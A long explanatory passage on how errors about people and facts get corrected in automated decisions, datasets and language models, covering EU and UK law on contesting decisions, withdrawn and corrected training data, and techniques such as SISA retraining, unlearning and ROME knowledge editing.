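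A reasonable inference can also be false, as it was for the five in 100 low-risk borrowers who defaulted. The bank's method would satisfy the proposed right, which would do nothing about those five mistakes. The right would do more for people misjudged by a badly built model, because the organisation that has the test results would have to show that its method works. Counting how often equally good models disagree, as Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, could be part of that evidence.

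### New rules in the EU and the UK

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right would cover Ms Keller's case, since the Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions that a human helped make. But it would not entitle her to have the record corrected or the decision changed.

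A person seeking an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may have to wait for it. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force a few days earlier. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moves the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone uses such as benefits and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for other high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the European Commission's original proposal did not postpone that chapter, so the right may formally apply already. However, the right depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which the proposal did postpone. An organisation that refuses an explanation before December 2027 could plausibly argue that no system yet counts as high-risk.

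The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the current wording changes. The UK has replaced its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

| | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | UK since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
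| Solely automated significant decisions | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed in the same three situations | Generally allowed, with limits where they use sensitive data such as health records |
| Decisions needed for a contract | Allowed if automation is necessary | Allowed even if a human could have decided | No special exception needed |
| Human intervention and challenge | Guaranteed for consent and contract; otherwise left to the authorising law | Same as now | Guaranteed for all such decisions |

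Under the UK's change, a British benefits office no longer needs a special exception to let a program hold a payment to someone like Ms Keller, but it has to tell her about the decision, let her respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a clerk approving every score without looking should not count as involvement. Ministers can make regulations about what does count, which could widen or narrow the protection. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling.

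The Commission's proposal would also let controllers refuse a request to see personal data if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. That could make errors harder to find. Someone preparing a lawsuit over a refused loan might want their file both for the lawsuit and to check whether it was wrong, which they couldn't do without seeing it.

### Designing systems for challenge

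Marco Almada's *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) argues that a right to contest works only if designers plan for it from the beginning. A reviewer who receives Ms Keller's complaint needs to see the records used to calculate the score and have the power to change the outcome. If the software shows only the number 0.62, the reviewer can do little except agree with it. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, treats the right to contest as the high point of the GDPR's protections against automated decisions and argues that it must involve more than human intervention or a general objection.

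Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) compares existing procedures for challenging decisions. These procedures differ in whether the law prescribes steps and deadlines or sets only a general standard, and in whether it defines what counts as a wrong decision. Article 22 gives very little detail on either point. The American credit-reporting rules are much more detailed, but bureaus still reduced people's letters to codes, so precise deadlines don't guarantee a serious investigation.

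*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), a research review by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, identifies five features of a contestable system and six practices for developing one. The features include explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. Several of the practices extend beyond individual cases, such as monitoring the system after launch and involving third parties in its oversight. In a later study, Alfrink's team showed 17 civil servants a concept video of camera cars that city residents could challenge. The interviews highlighted problems that software alone would not solve, including whether the city had the capacity to respond to what people raised.

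Employees who use an AI system may also need a way to contest it, as the Helios officers did. *When AI Gets It Wrong* (Ur Rehman and Chen, 2025) proposes to study whether employees are more likely to contest a system when the process is accessible and when they feel safe speaking up.

Little direct evidence exists on how often people use Article 22. In a European Commission survey from 2019, about 61 percent of respondents had heard of the right to correct their data and 16 percent had used it. About 41 percent had heard of the right to have a say in automated decisions and about 8 percent had used it. Even 8 percent may be too high, since people can easily mistake an ordinary complaint for the use of a legal right.

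American health insurance provides better data on outcomes, although people, software or both may make the original decisions. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare programme for older people fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82 percent of the appealed denials they reviewed, or roughly 310,000.

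About 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so a smaller share of the rest would be overturned. But even if only a quarter of the unchallenged denials were wrong, that would be 700,000 errors, more than twice as many as appeals corrected. An organisation that counts only successful appeals will underestimate its errors, perhaps by a wide margin.

### Individual burdens and collective remedies

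Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to make good use of individual rights over automated decisions. To take every step available under the GDPR, Ms Keller, while going without her housing benefit, might have to write to the register, the credit bureau and the benefits office, and then complain to a regulator or go to court if any of them refused.

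The UK's electronic visas show how heavy that burden can become. They have replaced paper immigration documents, and people need them to prove to employers and landlords that they may work or rent. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* explains that the system keeps no stable record of a person's status, but works it out each time by searching dozens of databases. An error in any of them can so change what a landlord sees, and a screenshot of an earlier, correct result is not official proof.

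Some of the underlying records were already faulty. In 2024, reports emerged of biographical and biometric errors, including merged identities, affecting more than 76,000 people in the UK government's immigration database, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country's troubled immigration IT systems*.

One man's account showed an expired student visa instead of his new spouse visa, along with the wrong passport details, for almost half a year. Computer Weekly's *UK data watchdog accused of dragging feet on eVisa investigation* reports that the data protection regulator found the errors had breached the law. Two other people, who could not prove their status for six and nine months, took the Home Office to the High Court over its refusal to issue alternative proof. They lost in March 2026, but the case was not decided on data protection law.

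The Home Office has issued more than 10 million eVisas and maintains that the vast majority of people use them without problems. Even if that is true, an error rate of 1 percent would affect 100,000 people. The Home Office received 116,011 eVisa enquiries between April and October 2025, but some may have been simple questions, and it had not published the number of errors. Someone with a faulty record therefore can't easily show that the fault is common.

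In November 2025 the Open Rights Group and 18 other organisations asked the regulator to investigate the whole system. A group can collect cases from many people without each of them having to understand the law. But a collective complaint also depends on an authority willing to act, and five months later the regulator was still considering whether to open a formal investigation.

The GDPR already allows some collective action. Article 80 lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, and lets member states allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer association could sue Meta without such authorisation. Regulators can also order a controller to correct records and notify the recipients. The Court held in 2024 that regulators can order unlawfully held data to be erased even if nobody has asked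 for it. Such an order could have helped people who never learned why the border officers had stopped them.

Compensation is harder to obtain as a group. An EU directive that has applied since June 2023 requires member states to let approved organisations seek redress for groups of consumers, including under the GDPR. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because damage had to be proved for each person. The EU Court of Justice also requires actual damage for compensation under the GDPR, but the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

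Collective remedies probably work best for a faulty method or a missing correction channel, where one order can help everyone. The hundreds of separate tribunal losses over Robodebt are a good argument for them. They work less well for mistakes like Ms Keller's, which depend on facts about one person. A regulator could order the court register to check every debtor's date of birth, but somebody would still have to compare her details with those of the other Anna Keller.

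## Withdrawn datasets and retracted papers in training data, from 2019

European law obliges the keeper of a court register to tell recipients about a correction, but the keeper has to know who they are. People can often download a public machine learning dataset without leaving a name, so its publisher may not know whom to notify.

Copies made for machine learning also tend to lose correction notices. The French version of a 2002 EU directive on drivers' working time required records to be kept for at least one year, which the EU later corrected to two. The correction is on the EU's legal website, but a developer who copies only the directive's text will leave it out. If someone then merges that copy into a collection of several hundred thousand documents, nobody is likely to look up the directive again. The collection stays frozen under a version number so that researchers who use it can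 compare their results.

### Face datasets after their withdrawal

In April 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, and researchers at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained videos of people on the university's campus. Critics had shown that some of Microsoft's "celebrities" were private people who had never consented, and the Duke team had broken the rules for research on human subjects. The objections were about consent rather than accuracy, but withdrawing a dataset involves the same problem as correcting one, because copies are scattered in many places.

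Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, a third dataset, or their derivatives. In a 20 percent sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses. Some of this research probably began before the withdrawals, but MS-Celeb-1M was also still easy to find. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, report that someone uploaded it to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft deleted it.

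Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC, but its derivatives were still in use. The most popular one contains images of single pedestrians cropped from the videos. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier account of the same research, they counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after the takedown. Of these, 116 used derived datasets, according to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020). Removing the original could therefore have stopped only a small share of this work.

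Peng and colleagues also found 21 code repositories on GitHub that offered models already trained on MS-Celeb-1M. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using the dataset in December 2022. The two studies used different search methods, so the lower number does not show that people had stopped using the dataset.

Microsoft's licence had limited the dataset to non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution. When Microsoft withdrew the dataset, it also took down the website that held the official copy of the licence. Only 3 of the 21 repositories repeated the non-commercial restriction.

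Luccioni and colleagues examined six datasets that their creators had wholly or partly withdrawn. Tiny Images, which contained offensive labels, was the only one whose creators publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Three of the others disappeared from their websites without explanation, and a researcher who finds a dead link can't tell whether the dataset was withdrawn for ethical reasons or its hosting lapsed. The notice for Tiny Images left the status of its derivatives unclear, and two popular ones, the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stayed in use.

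People may also keep using a faulty dataset when a better version exists. Up to 10 percent of the CIFAR test images had duplicates among the training images, so a model could classify them correctly from memory. Other researchers published a repaired version, but many people still use the original. Luccioni and colleagues blame scattered hosting and poor communication. Researchers probably also stay with the original because they can't compare scores on the repaired images directly with years of older results.

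Deleting every copy of a withdrawn dataset can also hinder audits. If a company trained a product on the dataset, auditors may need the data to find out what the product learned. Luccioni and colleagues therefore suggest that creators keep a sealed copy for approved research.

### What hosting sites do now

Luccioni and colleagues proposed that anyone who withdraws a dataset publish a report with the reasons, a timetable and a way to appeal. They also proposed that each dataset have a permanent identifier, which only about 3 percent of computer-vision datasets had at the time, and that a leading conference or professional body keep a central register. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives hosting sites a similar role. They can assign a new version number whenever a file changes and keep the withdrawal report online after the data is removed.

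A warning that a dataset has been withdrawn can easily disappear along with the page that carries it. Papers with Code, a catalogue of research datasets, marked MS-Celeb-1M as withdrawn. Hugging Face, a major host of AI models and datasets, later absorbed the catalogue, and a user named Arnaud complained in a post, *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, that he could no longer find his datasets. His post doesn't mention withdrawal marks. Hugging Face also publishes a record of legal takedown notices, but it helps only people who think to check it.

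A host may remove a faulty dataset for reasons unrelated to the fault. The data-sharing site Kaggle hosted a dataset of pictures that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial weakness, and some were photographs of celebrities. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), Kaggle removed the dataset months after critics had flagged it, and only for infringing intellectual property. A journal whose pictures were in the dataset had complained. Retraction Watch also reports that several papers based on such datasets have been retracted, but others have appeared since.

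LAION, a non-profit organisation, has come closest to offering a correction that people with copies of a dataset can apply themselves. Its LAION-5B dataset lists billions of links to captioned images. LAION took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version in August 2024, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). LAION removed 2,236 links, and anyone with a derived dataset can compare it with the new version and delete the same entries. This works only if the derived dataset kept the links and its holder checks them. In *Questions, answered*, LAION says it cannot act on old releases circulating on file-sharing networks.

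Newer datasets often come with a withdrawal policy. *HABIT* (2026), a set of videos for training robots, promises to remove a participant who withdraws from its creators' own copies within 14 business days, but warns that they cannot recall downloads. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of faked videos, will go only to verified researchers. Its creators will record who they are, notify them of withdrawals and require them to delete the data.

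Other creators make corrections and deletions only in new versions. The policy for *MONET* (2026), an image dataset, is to keep old versions online so that others can reproduce results, but to correct only the latest. Posts deleted from the original platforms stay in *SURGE* (2026), a dataset of social media posts, until its next release. Its creators tell researchers who want to reproduce a result to use the version that produced it, which includes posts that people have since deleted.

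### Corrected laws, standards and papers

Official corrections state both the wrong text and the right one, so researchers can use them to measure how often an error survives in training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) used three kinds: EU *corrigenda*, which state how a passage of law should read; verified *errata* from the editors of Internet standards; and retractions from scientific journals.

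| What Gracia looked for | Where | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| 2,082 corrected passages of EU law | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 1,989 still in the wrong form (95.5%) |
| 1,764 corrected passages of EU law | FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages | At least 124 copied in the wrong form (7.0%) |
| 2,321 errata in Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, a similar collection | At least 60 copied in the wrong form (2.6%) |
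| 38,422 retracted papers | peS2o, a collection of scientific papers | About 12,200 present (32%) |

The percentages measure different things. The first row covers acts in the dataset and shows whether their text is corrected. The two web rows show whether anyone had copied a particular passage at all, so 7 percent does not mean that the other 93 percent appeared correctly.

The legal dataset's figure is high because the dataset holds acts as the EU first published them. Gracia found no corrigenda in the files he checked, though his search could test only about 70 percent of the relevant corrections. His first search rule failed its accuracy check, with 24 of 30 results correct, so he changed it and got 30 of 30 on a new sample.

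Many corrections are minor. In a random sample of 100 uncorrected passages, 46 had errors that changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without scope, the most debatable category, the number falls to 20. The drivers' records are one serious case. In another, the Italian version of a reporting law applied to companies with an average of exactly 500 employees instead of more than 500. Gracia studied only corrections to a single language version, so a reader of another version might never have seen the mistake.

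Of the 124 errors he found on the web, 113 were on pages outside the EU's own sites. One of the standards errata concerns a page that gives an option number as 51 instead of 53, which could make software fail. But the standards result is less robust. When Gracia dated each erratum by its last update instead of its first report, only 2 of the 60 remained, mostly because many records had been updated during a migration in 2019.

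About 79 percent of the retracted papers in peS2o had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection, judging by a sample of 145. Retraction doesn't necessarily mean a paper's findings are false, since a plagiarised result can be true. Among the matched papers, the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27 percent, plagiarism for 11 percent and duplicate publication for 10 percent, and some gave more than one reason.

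### What models answer

Gracia then wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and tested five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba on them without supplying any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither the wrong version nor the corrected one. Another 127 gave one of the two, and 57 of those (45 percent) gave the wrong one. Because there were few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 60 percent. Only one answer was some form of "I don't know."

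The rate was 53 percent for errors of scope and 32 percent for the rest. All five models gave the outdated answer that a safety test for plastics that touch food is optional, although the corrected law makes it mandatory.

A rate of 45 percent is close to what guessing would produce. Gracia therefore showed the models both versions and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. Since he showed each pair in both orders, a model that always chose the second passage would score exactly 50 percent.

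He then labelled one passage as the original and the other as a corrigendum, and gave their dates. The four larger models now chose the corrected version in 99 to 100 percent of cases, and the smallest in 65 percent. This was an easy test because the labels identified the correction. It shows that these models can use a label in a prompt, but it does not show whether they would learn from one in their training data.

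Gracia did not show that the wrong answers came from the datasets he had searched. He compared a model trained on a collection that includes the legal dataset with the original model it was built from, and expected the legally trained model to prefer the wrong passages more often. It preferred them in 53.0 percent of pairs, against 54.6 percent for the original model, a difference that could easily be chance.

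A single AI model, Claude, did all the readings and judgements. Two other AI systems reviewed the severity ratings in place of the lawyer Gracia had planned to use, and a law student checked only a few examples. Six of the study's controls failed. Gracia reports these failures and has published the readings, but he co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

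In 2025, Mike Thelwall and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 high-profile articles that had been retracted or had raised concerns. Its reports did not mention the retractions. The test did not show whether the model lacked this information or failed to use it.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 161 well-known articles retracted before October 2023. Thelwall gave the models each article's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted. The models had no web access, but their training data ran to about mid-2024. They identified only 18, 16 and 12 percent of the articles as retracted, and their explanations were usually wrong when they gave details.

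All three models identified the same 14 retracted articles, where chance would have produced about one at most, and they rarely called a sound article retracted. The models evidently had some information about retractions. These were famous cases, so models without web access would probably do worse on obscure ones. A model with web access could look up the retraction notice, but only if it runs a search.

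### Generated text as training data

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique, shows how an error can pass from old papers into models and back into new papers. In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them apparently joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. The phrase appeared again decades later in Iranian papers, probably through a separate translation error, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same.

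The researchers asked several models to complete passages from the old papers. Older models such as GPT-2 did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 and some later ones did. The researchers could not inspect the companies' training data, but they inferred from the models' behaviour that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. By then the phrase had appeared in about two dozen papers, some of which may have had help from a language model.

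This error was unusually easy to trace because hardly anyone would invent the phrase independently. The one-year limit for drivers' records has no such distinctive wording. Suppose a model gives that limit to someone writing a guide for haulage firms, who rewords it and puts the guide online. A web crawler then collects the guide, and a later model trains on it. The guide does not link to the corrigendum, and a search for the directive's original wording would not find it. Gracia considers this kind of loop plausible but did not measure it.

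Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, calls the result "synthetic consensus" in his essay *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026). He means that a claim looks well supported because many texts repeat it, although nobody has rechecked it. In his clearest example, which did not involve AI, researchers were still citing a falsified trial of omega-3 supplements favourably 11 years after its retraction in 2008. Models could speed this up by producing more texts that appear independent.

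Hu also cites research on "model collapse", in which models trained indiscriminately on generated text lose the rarer parts of the original data. This loss of variety doesn't show how often a particular false fact survives. Training on *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a public dataset of posts by AI agents, reduced a model's abilities about as much as training on the same amount of text from Reddit. That is somewhat reassuring about general quality, but an average score like this would not reveal whether the model had learned a particular false statement.

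### Labels that travel with the text

Gracia proposes attaching a machine-readable label to each document, with a link to its correction or retraction. Publishers of corrections already provide most of what this requires. The EU's website links laws to their corrigenda, the editors of Internet standards publish machine-readable errata, and Crossref, which registers scientific papers, shares retraction data. OpenAlex, a free index of research, flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up.

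Dataset builders would have to read these labels. They need to keep each document's identifier when they copy it, check it against the lists, and check again before every release. This takes little work for a collection of laws or papers. It would help little with the 113 errors on other websites, because those pages usually have no identifier linking them to the law they quote.

Builders also have to decide what to do with a labelled document. They can replace a faulty law with the corrected text, but a retracted paper has no corrected version. Dropping the paper would leave every news story that repeated its findings in the training data, and could also remove the warning. Keeping it with a clear notice might work better. Three retracted articles that Thelwall found by accident had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when he supplied the full text, the models recognised this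 in eight of nine cases. Again, though, the label was in the prompt rather than in the training data.

Models can't replace the labels by detecting bad papers. When Thelwall asked Google's model whether published articles contained "clear errors", its answer was yes for at least 97 percent of the articles in each journal, excluding those for which it gave no answer.

Someone also has to decide who may attach a label, since a false retraction notice could cause sound work to be ignored. Official publishers are the safest source, and the appeal procedure that Luccioni and colleagues propose for datasets would help with disputed cases. But it isn't clear that anyone has a duty to act on the labels. The GDPR's accuracy rules apply only to personal data, so they don't cover facts such as how many years a haulage firm must keep its records.

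Even a working system would pass on corrections slowly. If a dataset comes out once a year and a developer trains a model on it six months later, a correction that just misses one release takes 18 months to reach a model. Models already trained would need a different remedy, such as changing their weights or blocking the answer.

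## Changing what a trained model says about a fact, from 2020

Suppose a language model was trained on a web page that had copied the furniture debt from the court register. The register has since removed the entry and the page is gone, but any landlord who asks the model about Ms Keller still gets the answer that she owes €1,900. The model's developer has six ways to respond.

| Method | What the developer does | Main cost | What can remain wrong |
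|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model without the false page | Weeks or months of computing | Copies of the claim that nobody found |
| Partial retraining (SISA) | Retrains only the part that learned from the page | Lower accuracy on hard tasks | The same copies |
| Approximate unlearning | Trains the existing model further until the claim becomes unlikely | Damage to related knowledge | Traces that later training can revive |
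| Knowledge editing | Rewrites a few weights so that the answer changes | Some damage to similar facts | Conclusions that followed from the old answer |
| Supplying the fact | Puts the right fact in front of the question | A lookup for every question | The weights, whenever the lookup fails |
| Suppression | Blocks the answer | True answers lost with the false one | Reworded questions, and copies of the model elsewhere |

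### Retraining without the false page

Fully retraining a model without a page is the surest way to remove that page's influence, so Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use it to define success in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). A method counts as unlearning if it produces the same distribution of models as that retraining would. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random.

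Their SISA method (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) aims for the same guarantee with less work, but the developer has to set it up before training. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving the weights before each new slice. The finished models vote on every answer. To remove a record from slice 30 of shard 7, the developer reloads the weights saved before slice 30 and repeats the rest of that model's training without the record. The other models don't need retraining because their data never included it.

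With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests for a model trained on shopping data 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 requests on a model trained on pictures of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast. On ImageNet, a harder image task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model that had already learned general features cut that loss to about 2 points. All of these models were classifiers. In a language model built this way, each part would learn from only a fraction of the text, and the provider would have to run every part for every answer.

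The savings also depend on the error being in few shards, and false claims get copied. If the debt appears on 60 web pages and the developer spread pages over 20 shards at random, the expected number of shards with at least one copy is

20 × (1 − 0.95^60) ≈ 19,

so the developer would have to retrain almost everything. With ten copies it would be about eight shards.

Removing every copy of a false claim doesn't give the new model the correct fact, so it may guess if someone asks about Ms Keller's debts. Some errors also never had a source. ChatGPT once described a Norwegian man with no criminal record as a murderer, apparently by making up the story, so its developer would have found no page to delete.

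### Unlearning without starting again

Most research therefore looks for approximate methods, which change the existing model and come without a guarantee, as Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, explains. The developer prepares a *forget set* of text to remove and a *retain set* of text that the model should still handle well. One common version trains the model further to minimise

*L*_retain(*θ*) − *λ* × *L*_forget(*θ*).

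*θ* stands for the weights, each *L* measures how badly the model predicts one of the two sets, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model towards predicting the forget set badly. If *λ* is too large, the model also gets worse at neighbouring facts, and if it is too small, the model retains the old fact.

Retraining a model often brings back facts that unlearning seemed to remove. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first set. For facts from pre-training, this recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The tested facts must still have been in the weights, since the retraining data did not contain them.

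Knowledge that a model was made to unlearn can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Many companies round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities. They found that models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. The unlearning methods change each weight only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. If unlearning shifts a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, both values round to 0.5.

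The developer also has to know what the model has learned about Ms Keller, and her request may mention only the one answer she saw. Staufer's test takes a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", swaps in up to 100 other values, and checks which version the model rates most likely. If the true one ranks first, the model has learned the association. The score also subtracts what the model would predict for people with similar names. Across 200 people and 15 models, larger models had memorised more, and models had memorised more about people with a bigger web presence. A developer could run the same comparison on a false statement, but it would still be unreliable for two people who are both called Anna Keller.

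### How ROME rewrites one fact

*Knowledge editing* replaces the old answer with a new one. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed one of the best-known methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), partly to find out where a model stores its facts. In the running example from their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), they edit the model to say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris.

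A GPT model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. The text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state, so that at layer *l*

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*).

The attention part *a* brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part *m* works on one token at a time.

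To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model three times on "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The *clean* run gives the normal answer, "Seattle".
2. The *corrupted* run adds random noise to the tokens of the tower's name, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. The *restored* run keeps the noise but puts back a single hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carried the fact. The effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 points. At that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the feed-forward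 parts and 1.6 points for the attention parts. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

They then treat one of these layers as a store of keys and values. Its matrix *W* maps a key, which identifies the subject, to a value, which encodes the model's stored information about that subject. The matrix holds many such pairs. Editing a fact takes three steps.

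- *Find the key.* They run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and average the numbers that reach the matrix. Call the result *k*.
- *Find the value.* They search for an output *v* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's general idea of the subject steady, so that the Space Needle doesn't turn into something else.
- *Rewrite the matrix.* They look for a new matrix *Ŵ* that gives exactly *Ŵk* = *v* and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible.

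The last step has an exact solution:

```
Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ     where     Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)
```

*C* summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia, and *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k* cancels the denominator and leaves *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. The change to the matrix is one column of numbers times one row, which is called a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

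The formula also gives the effect on every other subject. For a subject with key *j*, the output moves by the same gap *v* − *Wk*, multiplied by

*s*(*j*) = (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*j* / (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*.

This factor is 1 for the Space Needle and close to 0 for a subject with a very different key. If it were 0.3 for another tower in Seattle, that tower's value would change by 30 percent as much as the Space Needle's, which might be enough to make the model output that this tower is in Paris too.

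Meng and colleagues tested ROME by writing 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They chose falsehoods because the model had not already learned them.

| | New answer more likely than the old one | Same test, question reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
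| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The test is lenient because the new answer only has to score higher than the old one, and a third answer might score higher still. Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found a bigger problem in much of the later research, where many tests gave the model the beginning of the right answer while scoring the rest. When the models had to write whole answers unaided, editing methods succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports.

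The location theory is also less certain than ROME's results suggest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer was almost useless for predicting which layer was best to edit. A developer can still use ROME, but should choose the layer by trying several.

A rank-one change leaves a recognisable pattern in the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this pattern can reveal which layer someone edited, so an auditor might find edits that a developer never announced. The developer can also subtract the change if the correction turns out to be wrong, at least if the matrix has not changed since.

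### The facts that should change too

Suppose the model has learned from an outdated page that Ms Keller works for a translation agency in Vienna. She now works at a hospital in Zurich, and the developer edits her employer. The city of her workplace, her employer's country and the names of her colleagues should all change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes *ripple effects* and test for them in six ways:

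| Question after the edit | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| In which country is her employer? | Switzerland | Combining the new fact with facts about the hospital |
| Where does Jonas Keller's sister work? | The hospital | Reaching the new fact through another person |
| Who works at the hospital? | A list that now includes her | Logical consequences of the new fact |
| Where does Dr A. Keller work? | The hospital | Other names for the same person |
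| Does she still teach at the evening school? | Yes | Keeping her other jobs |
| When was she born? | The same date as before | Leaving unrelated facts alone |

How her home address should change is harder to decide, and no editing formula specifies it. She has probably moved, but she might commute or work remotely, so the model should assign a lower probability to her living in Vienna without treating it as settled that she lives in Zurich.

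ROME's formula helps explain why an edit fails to carry over to related facts. The edit acts when the model reads Ms Keller's name. "Who works at the hospital?" doesn't contain her name, so the hospital's key receives almost none of the change. Meng and colleagues found the same limit with landmarks, where "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" needed two separate edits. The model fails on the question about Jonas Keller's sister for a different reason. It first has to work out who the sister is, and if it does so only after the edited layer, the edit comes too early to help. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues found that models tend to answer such questions in stages, retrieving the second fact in later layers.

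Cohen and colleagues built a test set of 5,000 edits and tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did badly on most of the six tests. Larger models did better. Editing popular subjects led to more logical errors, perhaps because so many other facts depend on them. Many edits were deliberately false, such as making London the capital of France, which may make the test harsher than real correction. Much of a model's other information about France conflicts with that edit, whereas a true correction may already fit the rest of the model's information.

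*MQuAKE* (2023) confirmed the pattern with edits that reflected real changes in the world, such as a new head of state. Most methods were nearly perfect on the edited facts, but accuracy on questions that combined several facts dropped well below the unedited model's. It fell further when the researchers made hundreds or thousands of edits at once. Having the model write out its intermediate steps helped a good deal, because the next step could then use the edited fact from the text. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which builds on this technique, notes that performance generally falls as the number of steps rises.

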